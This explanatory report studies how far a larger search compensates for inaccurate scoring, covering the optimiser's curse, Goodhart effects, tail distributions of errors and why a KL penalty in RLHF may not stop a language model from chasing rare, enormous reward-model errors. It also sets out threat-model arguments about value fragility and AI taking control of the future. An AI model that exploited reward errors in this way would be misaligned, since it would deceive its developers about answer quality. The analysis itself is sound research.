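# Whether optimisers with limited accuracy can reach near-optimal outcomes

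## What does it mean for an optimiser to have limited accuracy?

An optimiser is a system, such as a chess program or a person choosing a flat, that scores options and picks one that scores highly. The more options it compares, the more likely it is that a very good one is among them. Whether it picks that one depends on how closely its scores follow the options' real value. How far a larger search can make up for inaccurate scores is a question in statistics and decision theory, and part of a long dispute about whether advanced AI could ruin the human future.

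A parcel company uses a program to plan its routes. The program generates 1,000 plans for the coming year and forecasts the share of parcels that will arrive on time under each one. The company carries out the plan with the highest forecast. Each plan is an *option*, and the number of options the program compares is its *search size* (N), here 1,000. An option's *true value* (V) is how well it would actually do on the objective, which here is the share of parcels that would arrive on time if the company used that plan. The forecast is the program's *estimate* (M), and the *error* is the estimate minus the true value, so M = V + error. Engineers call the same procedure *best-of-N* when they have a language model write N answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the scores.

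*Accuracy* (ρ) is the correlation between estimates and true values across the options. If errors are unrelated to true values, it has a simple form:

ρ = σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_E²)

Here σ_V is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_E is the standard deviation of the errors. When the two are equal, ρ is about 0.71, and when σ_E is 1.7 times σ_V, ρ is about 0.5. At ρ = 1, the plan with the highest estimate is also the best on the list. As ρ approaches 0, choosing the plan with the highest estimate becomes no better than picking at random, provided the values and errors have bell-shaped distributions.

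The formula implies that accuracy depends on the options as much as on the evaluator. A forecast that is correct to within two percentage points sorts plans well if their true shares range from 40% to 95%, but it is nearly useless if they all lie between 93% and 95%.

Some errors do no harm. If the program overlooks a public holiday that delays every plan equally, all the estimates are too high by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. But if it has no record of a bridge that will close in March, it overestimates every plan that crosses the bridge, and those plans fill the top of the list. A single correlation between estimated and true values can also hide errors in the top entry, because it averages over the whole list while the company acts only on that entry.

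### Three ways to miss the best plan

The bridge is a case of *prediction error*, a mistake about which world state an action will bring about. *Evaluation error* is a mistake about how good a given world state is. The program could make an evaluation error even if it knew exactly where every van would be at every minute of the year. It would still have to work out the share of parcels delivered on time, and if checking all ten million took too long, it might check only 50. Its estimate for a plan with a true share of 90% would then typically be about four percentage points too high or too low. Checking more parcels would reduce this error. For an objective such as the welfare of a population, there may be no similar way to reduce it, and an agent with a full description of a possible future could still misjudge how good that future is.

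The remaining limit is the set of plans the program generates. The company's best option might be to open a second depot, but the program only rearranges routes from the existing one. Better forecasts will not help, because forecasts can only be used to rank plans that the program has generated. Its 1,000 plans are also a tiny sample of the possible ones, since a single van with 20 stops can visit them in more than two quintillion orders.

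So the shortfall from the best possible plan has two parts:

shortfall = (best possible plan − best plan on the list) + (best plan on the list − chosen plan)

A larger search shrinks the part in the first bracket but can increase the part in the second, which depends on accuracy. *Near-optimal* means close in true value to the best option available, so whether an outcome qualifies can depend on whether "available" refers to the list or to everything the company could have done.

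Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a reason to doubt that even a sufficiently advanced agent could escape limited accuracy. In the textbook picture, an agent has a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward (the arg max). Their character Alexei fits this picture. He plays a video game from outside and can hold the entire game in his head. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Every real agent is in Emmy's position. The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment and is itself impossible to compute.

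Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reaches a similar conclusion from computational limits. Always taking the action that maximises a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), given one's beliefs, is intractable, so any physical system with goals only approximates it. She places such systems on something like a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. Both arguments show that perfect accuracy is out of reach in general, but neither gives a value for ρ, so a given agent could fall short by a little or a lot.

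### Measuring the search in bits

Real agents rarely write out a list and score every line of it, so it helps to have a measure of search that does not depend on the method. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed treating optimisation as selection. Count the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and call the result p. The optimisation power is then

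bits = log₂(1/p)

Choosing the best of 1,024 options is 10 bits of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of choosing the second best of eight, which is 2 bits because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. Doubling the number of options searched adds one bit, so choosing the best of the parcel program's 1,000 plans is just under 10 bits, and choosing the best of a million would be about 20.

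The count of bits depends only on the result. A dispatcher who designs a one-in-a-million plan has exerted about 20 bits, the same as a program that drew a million plans at random and kept the best. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials, which is a fair complaint if the aim is to measure effort. But the omission is useful here because it lets us define "search size" even for an agent that never lists its options, as roughly the number of random draws needed to find something equally good.

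When accuracy is imperfect, the same choice has two different bit counts, one for estimated value and one for true value. The parcel program's choice ranks first out of 1,000 plans by estimate, which is log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Suppose it ranks 40th by true value. Then 40 plans in 1,000 are at least as good, and the program has achieved log₂(25), or about 4.6 bits, on true value. The rest of the selection favoured plans whose value was overestimated, which is why the chosen plan tends to be worth less than its estimate (the *optimiser's curse*).

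However, bits measure only how an outcome ranks, not how much better it is than the others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the second-best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The paper describes attempts to build utilities into the measure, but none satisfied its authors. A reader's comment under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1 and half of them score at least 0.99. One bit of selection is enough to get a solution from that half, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

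### Growing without limit and getting close to the best

That example separates the question of whether the agent's score can rise without bound as its search grows from the question of whether the agent comes close to the best option available. People often treat these as one question.

When the objective has a ceiling of 1, as the on-time share does, the agent may come very close to the best possible score with little effort, but the ceiling does not guarantee this. Opening a combination lock is also scored between 0 and 1, and an agent that cannot tell a nearly right combination from a completely wrong one will usually stay at 0, however cleverly it ranks its guesses.

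Now suppose the parcel company cares about profit, and that profit has no upper limit. We measure each plan's profit relative to that of a plan drawn at random, using invented figures. Each tenfold increase in the size of the search raises the profit of the best plan on the list by £10 million. Because the program's forecasts are imperfect, the profit of the plan it picks rises by only £7 million on average.

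| Plans compared | Best plan on the list | Chosen plan | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 42 | 18 |

In the table, the company's profit rises as the search grows, but it stays at 70% of what the best plan on the list would earn, so the gap between the two widens. More search therefore raises profit, but the program never finds a plan that is nearly the best. Whether real searches behave like this depends on how the values and the errors are distributed.

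A claim about near-optimality therefore has to state whether the gap is absolute or a fraction, and a fraction needs a starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that adding a constant to every score in a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so only ratios of differences are meaningful. Adding 100 to each figure in the first row of the table would make the program seem to achieve 107 out of 110, or 97% of the best, without changing what it does. Measuring from an option drawn at random, as the table does, avoids this problem.

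How much an optimiser can improve outcomes also depends on the domain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what happens to the calculation when a domain makes some desirable outcomes impossible, and gave games as examples. Intelligence doesn't help at fair roulette, helps a little at blackjack, and helps a great deal at chess. An agent can therefore be near-optimal at roulette without doing anything clever.

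### The agent's objective and what people value

So far, "true value" has meant value according to the agent's own objective. Most worry about AI is instead about the gap between that objective and what people want.

Even with perfect forecasts, the parcel program could find a plan under which 99.8% of parcels arrive on time because the drivers skip their breaks and run red lights. The program would be correctly pursuing the objective it was given, but the company would have chosen the wrong objective. The company wanted safe streets and a workforce that does not resign as well as punctual parcels, but it used the on-time share as a *proxy*, a measurable score in place of what people really want. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal when someone optimises it strongly. Demski and Garrabrant write that people do not fully know what they want, and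 that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what they ask for and what they want.

The equation M = V + error covers both situations, which makes them easy to confuse. In the forecasting problem, V is the on-time share and M is the program's forecast of it. In the proxy problem, V is everything the company and its neighbours care about, M is the on-time share itself, and the error is whatever the share leaves out. The statistics can be identical. The implications for risk point in opposite directions:

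- An error about its own objective makes the agent less effective. It picks worse plans than it could have, and that applies to harmful plans as well as useful ones.
- An error in specifying human values can leave the agent fully effective at the wrong thing. Better forecasts then help it to find the plan with the red lights.

An ineffective agent can still be unsafe. A program that has no data on a weak bridge may send heavy vans across it. Incompetent planners have always caused this kind of harm, and it does not come from a planner's skill. A real system will usually have both kinds of error at once, so it helps to ask which kind an argument about "inaccurate" AI concerns.

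### Where the question arose

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, which fills the universe with one highly optimised experience, repeated endlessly. This mind has a flawed objective but is excellent at finding what scores highest on it. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2019 and at greater length in 2022, questioning among other things whether small errors in learned values would be so destructive. Much of the later discussion was about what happens when something searches hard for the highest score under an imperfectly learned standard. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, stated *value fragility* more generally, in a form that applies to two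 humans as much as to a human and a machine: under extreme optimisation, slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions.

Accuracy matters in two arguments, both of which appear in Grace's outline of the case for AI catastrophe. The first, from value fragility, is that a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong version of human values would produce a future of little worth. The second, from superior planning, is that AI systems more capable than people could take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

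Both arguments need an agent that is reasonably accurate about its own objective, since an agent that cannot tell its good plans from its bad ones will neither reach the extremes of that objective nor outmanoeuvre anyone. It is less clear how accurate the agent must be, and the two arguments may require different levels of accuracy. The fragility argument assumes that the agent finds plans that rank high enough on its objective for a small flaw in that objective to cause a large loss. To overpower its rivals, an agent only has to plan sufficiently better than they do, which it could do even if its plans were far from the best available.

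## What happens when the search grows but accuracy does not?

The simplest way to study limited accuracy is a model in which true values and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The parcel company again cares about profit, measured relative to a plan picked at random. The model has these rules:

- Each plan's true value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_V.
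- Each plan's error is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_E. This spread is the same for strange plans as for familiar ones.
- The program carries out the plan with the highest estimate.

The errors here are the program's mistakes about profit, the objective it actually pursues. Since σ_V and σ_E are fixed, so is accuracy (ρ), and only the search size N varies.

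### How good is the best of N draws?

The results all depend on m(N), the average value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million.

It grows slowly because extreme draws become rare very quickly. The largest of N draws usually lies near the level that only one draw in N exceeds. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding a high level x shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). Setting that equal to 1/N and solving for x gives

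m(N) ≈ √(2 ln N)

*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that m(N) never exceeds √(2 ln N). This approximation is a little too high, giving 3.72 for a thousand draws and 5.26 for a million. Ma and Tian (2025) state the standard correction, which subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)) and lowers the figure for a thousand draws to 3.12, slightly below the true average. The formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is correct to within about 0.01 for the search sizes used here.

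These are averages. In a single search, the best of a thousand draws lies between 2.68 and 4.05 about 95% of the time.

### From the best plan to the chosen plan

True values are normal draws with standard deviation σ_V, so the best plan on the list is worth σ_V·m(N) on average. We can find the average value of the plan the program chooses in three steps.

1. An estimate is a true value plus an independent error, so estimates are also normal, with standard deviation σ_M = √(σ_V² + σ_E²). The highest of N estimates is therefore σ_M·m(N) on average.
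2. Only part of a high estimate is real. True values account for a share σ_V²/σ_M² of the variance in the estimates, and this share equals ρ². When both distributions are normal, a plan with estimate M has an expected true value of ρ²M.
3. The chosen plan is therefore worth ρ²·σ_M·m(N) on average. Since ρ = σ_V/σ_M, this simplifies to ρ·σ_V·m(N).

So the program gets a fraction ρ of what the best plan on its list would have earned, whatever the size of the list:

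best plan on the list = σ_V·m(N)

chosen plan = ρ·σ_V·m(N)

shortfall = (1 − ρ)·σ_V·m(N)

Suppose that σ_V and σ_E are both £1 million, which makes ρ about 0.71. The averages, in millions of pounds, are then as follows.

| Plans compared | Estimate of chosen plan | True value of chosen plan | Best plan on the list | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
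| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

As the search grows, the chosen plan's profit rises without limit, because m(N) does. But it stays at 71% of the best available profit, so the shortfall in pounds keeps growing too. If "near-optimal" means within 5% of the best plan on the list, the program needs an accuracy of at least 0.95, however long it searches.

The larger search finds a more profitable plan but leaves many more plans above it. The plan chosen from a thousand is worth £2.29 million. About 11 plans in every thousand are worth more, so it ranks around 12th. The plan chosen from a million is worth £3.44 million, and about 290 plans in every million are worth more. The smaller search achieves about 6.5 of a possible 10 bits of selection on true value, and the larger one about 11.7 of 20. As the search grows further, the share achieved falls towards ρ², which is one half here.

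### Disappointment and loss

In the table, a program that compares a thousand plans estimates that its choice will yield £4.58 million, but it gets £2.29 million. This shortfall is called the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper is about decision analysts, who estimate the value of each alternative open to a client and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In the paper, an alternative's "true value" is what the analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, which a $50,000 study can only estimate. Even if the errors in each estimate average zero, the client should expect to be disappointed, because an alternative is more likely to come top if the analysts have overestimated it.

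Their first example has three alternatives, each worth exactly zero. The estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. A client who chooses the alternative with the highest estimate is therefore disappointed by an average of 0.85. This average rises to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten.

But the client in this example has not made a bad choice, since every alternative was worth the same. This is why it helps to separate two quantities:

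disappointment = estimate of the chosen option − its true value

loss = true value of the best option − true value of the chosen option

Loss is the shortfall in the table above. It measures how much better the agent could have done with perfect judgement of the same options, whereas disappointment measures how wrong the agent's expectations were.

In Smith and Winkler's second example, which involves both disappointment and loss, the three alternatives are worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and the errors are as before. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original paper's figures for average disappointment with larger ones, because there had been a mistake in the simulation. When Δ is 1, the analysts pick the best alternative 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. The average loss works out at about 0.32. When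 Δ is 3, they pick the best alternative 98% of the time, and disappointment falls to 0.07. So disappointment falls steadily as the alternatives move apart, but loss is zero when they are equal, rises as they separate, and then falls again once mistakes become rare.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof of the curse that requires unbiased estimates but not normal distributions. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's estimate equals its true value on average. The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as large as the best true value, and the chosen option's true value cannot be larger than that. It also follows that the average loss cannot exceed the average disappointment. An agent can therefore use records of its forecasts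 and results to estimate a limit on its average loss. If its estimates are unbiased and its choices turn out £1 million worse than forecast on average, perfect judgement of the same options would have gained it at most £1 million more per choice on average.

Optimising harder can increase disappointment and still improve the outcome. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a 2019 post, illustrates the curse with a search for the perfect shoe, in which trying harder led to more disappointment. A commenter replied that if some options really are better than others, the optimiser will be disappointed but will still do better on average than someone who optimised less. The commenter added that this needs some assumptions about the errors, but thought those assumptions were fairly weak. The commenter is right in the normal model, where going from a thousand plans to a million raises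 average disappointment from £2.29 million to £3.44 million and raises profit by the same amount.

Correcting the estimates wouldn't change the choice in this model either. If the program multiplied every estimate by ρ², its forecasts would be right on average and the disappointment would vanish. But the plans would stay in the same order, so the program would choose the same plan, with the same loss.

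Disappointment is also much easier to observe than loss, because nobody finds out what the rejected options would have been worth. In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) studied 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects, each with between one and 33 alternatives. In total, the chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attributed only about 24% of this overrun to systematic bias and the rest to selection, although overruns are usually blamed on optimistic or dishonest planners. Their data had no final costs for the alternatives that nobody built, so the split depends on the statistical model they used to estimate those costs. Even if the split is right, it is little evidence about loss, because a project can run over budget and still have been the cheapest one available.

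### More search or better judgement?

In the normal model, each tenfold increase in the number of plans compared adds less profit than the one before. The invented profits in this report's first table rose by the same amount each time. With ρ at 0.71, going from 10 plans to 100 raises the chosen plan's profit by £0.69 million, going from 100 to 1,000 adds £0.52 million, and going from 100,000 to a million adds only £0.34 million. If every plan costs the same to score, comparing a million plans costs the company a thousand times as much as comparing a thousand, and raises its profit by half.

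Better accuracy multiplies the whole curve by a constant, so an agent that searches widely gains more from it. Suppose the company halves the typical error in its forecasts. Accuracy rises from 0.71 to 0.89, and the value of the best-looking of a thousand plans rises from £2.29 million to £2.90 million on average. To get the same improvement from search alone, the program would need to compare about 28,000 plans. If it already compares a million plans, halving the errors helps as much as extending the search to more than a billion.

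However, accuracy can't rise above 1, while the search can always grow. An agent with perfect judgement who compares a thousand plans gets £3.24 million on average. The program with ρ at 0.71 exceeds that average after comparing roughly 250,000 plans. A fast machine can therefore get better results than a careful human planner, even with worse judgement, if it compares enough plans.

The number of plans the program needs to compare depends heavily on how bad its judgement is. If its errors are ten times as large as the differences between plans, ρ is about 0.1, and the program gets only £0.32 million from a thousand plans and £0.49 million from a million. To match a perfect judge of a thousand plans, it would need to compare so many plans that the number has more than 200 digits. Mathematically, its score still has no upper limit, but no physical search could take advantage of that. We therefore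 learn very little from the score's unlimited growth until we know the accuracy.

### The assumptions behind the result

A million plans that all rearrange the same few routes are not a million independent draws. For normal values, Nobel's bound of σ√(2 ln N) holds even when the draws are related, but a set of related options will often fall well short of it. If all the plans are identical, a larger search gains nothing.

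Errors can also be related, and their effect then depends on which options share them. Smith and Winkler describe several strategies for a research project whose estimates all rely on the same probability of technical success. If that probability is too high, every estimate is too high. They also consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. When the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the client will usually expect too much. When the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. An error that is the same for every option, like the overlooked public holiday, does not change the ranking. But if only some plans share an error, like the missing bridge closure, comparing more of those plans will not average it out.

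The program achieves a constant fraction of the best available value because, in this model, the same share of any high estimate is real. When ρ² is one half, a plan estimated at £2 million is worth £1 million on average, and a plan estimated at £7 million is worth £3.5 million. This share is constant only because values and errors are both normally distributed. If profit has a ceiling, for example because the city sends only so many parcels, the true values will level off as the search grows. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, a very high estimate may be mostly error, and more search can stop helping.

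**Errors of the same size.** This is the assumption I would least expect a real planner to satisfy.

A forecasting program learns from routes the company has already run. A wider search will include plans unlike any of those routes, such as delivery by canal boat, and the program's errors on those plans are likely to be larger.

A commenter under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to Smith and Winkler's paper, uses a game with ten boxes of gold coins to show what can go wrong. Each box is labelled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by random amounts of up to about 20 coins in either direction. When the commenter generated the labels, the highest was 60. Someone who trusts the labels will take that box and get 45 coins, which is slightly worse than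 the average of 45.5 from picking a box at random.

The same thing can happen to the parcel company. Suppose the program compares 500 familiar plans, with true values and errors that both have a standard deviation of £1 million. Its choice is worth £2.15 million on average. Now add 500 strange plans whose true values have the same average and spread, but whose errors are three times as large. The highest estimate will almost always belong to a strange plan, and the average value of the chosen plan falls by more than half, to about £0.96 million. A comment under *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu with a similar result. If some estimates are sufficiently less reliable than others, the option that looks best can predictably be the wrong choice.

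## When does more search stop helping?

The plan at the top of a very long list has an extremely high estimate, either because the plan is extremely good or because the program has made an extremely large error. Comparing more plans raises the top estimate, which helps as long as a higher estimate is better evidence of a good plan.

Whether more search keeps helping depends on how quickly very high true values and very large errors become rare (the *tails* of the two distributions). In the normal model, the true value is on average the same fraction of the estimate, however high the estimate is. Other distributions give different results, even when accuracy (ρ) is the same.

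### One good plan in a million

Suppose one plan in a million would save the parcel company £1 million a year and the rest would save nothing. The errors in the program's forecasts average zero, have a standard deviation of £0.5 million, and are unrelated to whether a plan is good. The figures below are in millions of pounds.

If a plan has an estimate of m, how likely is it to be good? A good plan gets that estimate when its error is m − 1, and a worthless plan gets it when its error is m. Bayes' rule gives

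odds that the plan is good = (1 / 999,999) × f(m − 1) / f(m)

Here f(x) is the probability density of an error of size x, and 1/999,999 are the odds before anyone sees the estimate. So the answer depends on how the ratio f(m − 1) / f(m) behaves when m is large.

For normal errors of this size, f(x) is proportional to e^(−2x²), so the ratio is e^(4m − 2). This grows without limit, so a high enough estimate almost certainly belongs to a good plan. The odds that the plan is good are even when the ratio is a million, at an estimate of 3.95. A good plan reaches that estimate only with an error of 5.9 standard deviations, and a worthless plan only with an error of 7.9. About three plans in 10^15 have estimates that high, so the program must compare roughly 3 × 10^14 plans to expect one. Averaging over the variation in the top estimate between searches lowers the number of plans needed for even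 odds to about 2 × 10^14. At a million plans a second, comparing 3 × 10^14 plans would take about ten years.

The Laplace distribution has tails that shrink exponentially, with density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is 0.354 (the standard deviation divided by √2). For every estimate above 1, the ratio is e^(1/b), or 16.9. An estimate of 50 is therefore no better evidence than an estimate of 1, and the chance that the top plan is good levels off near 17 in a million.

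Student's t-distribution has heavier tails still. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, its density is proportional to 1/(1 + 4x²)², so the ratio is

[(1 + 4m²) / (1 + 4(m − 1)²)]²

This ratio peaks at 34, for an estimate of 1.21. It falls to 1.5 at an estimate of 10 and 1.04 at an estimate of 100. Errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so an estimate of 100 is hardly any evidence that the plan is good.

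Here is the chance, in millionths, that the plan with the highest estimate is a good one:

| Plans compared | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 17 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,600 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 10^12 | 190,000 | 17 | 1.0 |

With Laplace errors, the program gets almost all the benefit of searching from its first hundred plans. With Student-t errors, it does best with about a hundred plans, and a very long search is no better than picking a plan at random. With normal errors, a long enough search reaches the best possible result, because no plan is worth more than 1. In the earlier normal model, the best value on the list kept rising, so the program's choice never matched it.

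Accuracy is about 0.002 in every column, so the company could not tell from ρ which column it is in, though it might be able to tell from its past forecasts. An overestimate of more than five standard deviations occurs once in about 3.5 million forecasts with normal errors, once in 2,400 with Laplace errors and once in 620 with Student-t errors. But past forecasts are evidence about an extreme search only if the errors on strange new plans follow the same distribution.

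### General results for independent errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same patterns in a more general setting. They select the fraction α of options with the highest estimates, then calculate the average true value of those options, and the correlation between their estimates and true values, as α shrinks towards zero. In all but one of their theorems, errors are independent of true values.

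Their simplest case has true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential errors, which are like the upper half of a Laplace distribution. The average value of the selected options rises and then stops at a fixed level. That level is 0.90 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.66 if they have a standard deviation of 0.5. An option picked at random is worth 0.5 on average. (The paper's own formula puts the level too low, because it takes the variance of these true values to be 1 when it is 1/12.)

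With power-law errors, such as Student-t errors, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only as a fixed power of x. With more search, the average value then rises, falls, and ends up back at 0.5. As it falls, the correlation between estimate and value among the top options turns negative, because a power-law error that exceeds a high level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Worse options need larger errors to get into the top group, so they tend to overshoot by more and receive a disproportionate share of the very highest estimates.

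If true values also follow a power law and have a heavier tail than the errors, the very highest estimates become an almost perfect guide to true value. If the errors instead have a much heavier tail, more selection eventually makes the outcome worse.

When values and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between estimated and true values among the top options also falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors are a tenth as large as the differences between options, the correlation stays substantial until the agent is selecting about one option in 5 × 10^21. Even then, the average true value of the selected options keeps rising, so a vanishing correlation doesn't show that search has stopped helping.

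The labels for these outcomes changed between papers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added the category "benign" and redefined "strong":

| As selection gets stricter, true value | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| keeps rising towards its maximum, while the correlation fades | very weak | benign |
| levels off below its maximum | weak | weak |
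| rises, then falls back to the average | strong | weak |
| falls to its minimum | infinite, if there is no minimum | strong |

A "strong" Goodhart effect can therefore mean that the agent loses its earlier gains, or that it ends up with the worst possible result.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the agent's accuracy. Under this rule, an agent with an accuracy of 0.9 could narrow the options only to about the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require an accuracy of 0.99995. However, the rule comes from cases where true values have a ceiling, and it can be too strict in others. In one of the paper's examples, where values and errors both follow power laws, the rule predicts that further selection becomes harmful at about 8 bits, or one option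 in 256. The harm actually begins at about 22 bits, or one option in four million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved results that cover whole classes of distributions. They use the standard definition of a *heavy-tailed* distribution, one whose extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. They select every option whose estimate exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. Both of the following results assume that errors are independent of true values and that true values have a finite average:

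- If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average of all options.
- If the errors have tails that shrink faster than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.

Exponential and Laplace errors fall between the two conditions, which fits the level middle column in the table of parcel plans.

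In the earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran numerical tests with log-normal errors and true values between 0 and 1. The average value seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, but they could not prove that it did. The more general theorem implies that any such second rise must eventually reverse, because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent the failure

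If extreme scores are unreliable, keeping the optimiser close to familiar options seems sensible. Developers do this when they train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's ratings to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. They subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the original.

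The usual penalty is based on *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer is under the new model than under the original, averaged over the new model's answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model's average score can rise without limit while its KL divergence from the original stays close to zero.

The proof starts with the original model, for which F(t) is the chance of an answer scoring above some high level t. Now change the model so that it gives such answers with probability c/t and otherwise behaves as before. Those answers score at least t, so the average score rises by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

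(c/t) × ln(1/F(t))

With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), so −log F(t) equals t, and raising the average score by c requires a KL divergence from the original model of about c, however high t is. With a power-law tail such as F(t) = 1/t³, −log F(t) grows much more slowly than t, and the required divergence shrinks towards zero. Raising the average score by 10 in this way requires a divergence of about 0.15 when t is 1,000, and about 0.0003 when t is a million. The new model almost always answers as the original did, but on rare occasions it gives an answer with an enormous score.

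If the gigantic scores are errors, the answers don't improve. Kwa and colleagues show that when true quality is light-tailed, a model with a tiny KL divergence from the original can differ only slightly from it in average quality. The score can therefore be enormous while quality barely changes. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although "catastrophic" here means no better than the original model, which need not be a disaster.

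The theorem proves that such models exist and that the penalty fails to rule them out, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which could still allow quality to improve. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence to a fixed target, where rare, enormous errors can raise the score while adding little KL divergence. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

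Capping the reward prevents this failure but can introduce another. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading program with a capped reward would get no extra reward for the largest gains, and a matching floor would mean no extra penalty for the largest losses.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

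### When errors depend on true value

Independence is a strong assumption, because the kinds of plan on which a program makes larger errors may also differ in value.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light tails are not enough. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and the program scores all other options perfectly. The estimates are unbiased at every level of true value. But for an option to score 20, either it must really be worth 20, or an option worth about 1 must have an error of about 19. The error is vastly more likely. The options with the highest scores are therefore always mediocre ones, even though there is no limit to how good an option can be. (The paper says that their average value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because among the mediocre options the better ones need smaller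 errors.)

When errors depend on true value, selection can also do much worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have heavier tails for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. Checking the mean and variance of the errors at each level would not reveal the problem, which shows only in the shape of the tails.

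Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to study dependence more systematically. In their reassuring case, true values and errors are jointly normal and may be correlated. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance. When the estimate exceeds a high threshold m, the expected true value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the true values vary more than the errors do (a > b), then a + c is always positive, so raising the threshold always raises the expected true value. Otherwise, a + c can be negative, in which case stricter selection lowers the expected true value. But then the estimates and true values were negatively correlated from the start, and an agent that had checked its accuracy on ordinary options would already know this.

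In their other case, true values are exponentially distributed, with a minimum of zero, and errors follow a power law and tend to be largest when the true value is smallest. Selecting harder drives the expected true value to zero, the worst possible result. This happens faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because in this example a lighter tail ties extreme errors more tightly to very low values. So when errors and true values are related, the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine whether more selection helps.

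In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a recommendation algorithm serves content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designer picks the algorithm using a model of the user that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, predicted and actual satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate achieves an actual satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest predicted satisfaction achieves only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this is not compelling evidence about real systems. Their satisfaction formula also gives up to 100,000 points in a single round when the content matches the user's taste almost exactly, so a small mistake about that taste can greatly reduce the score.

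### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

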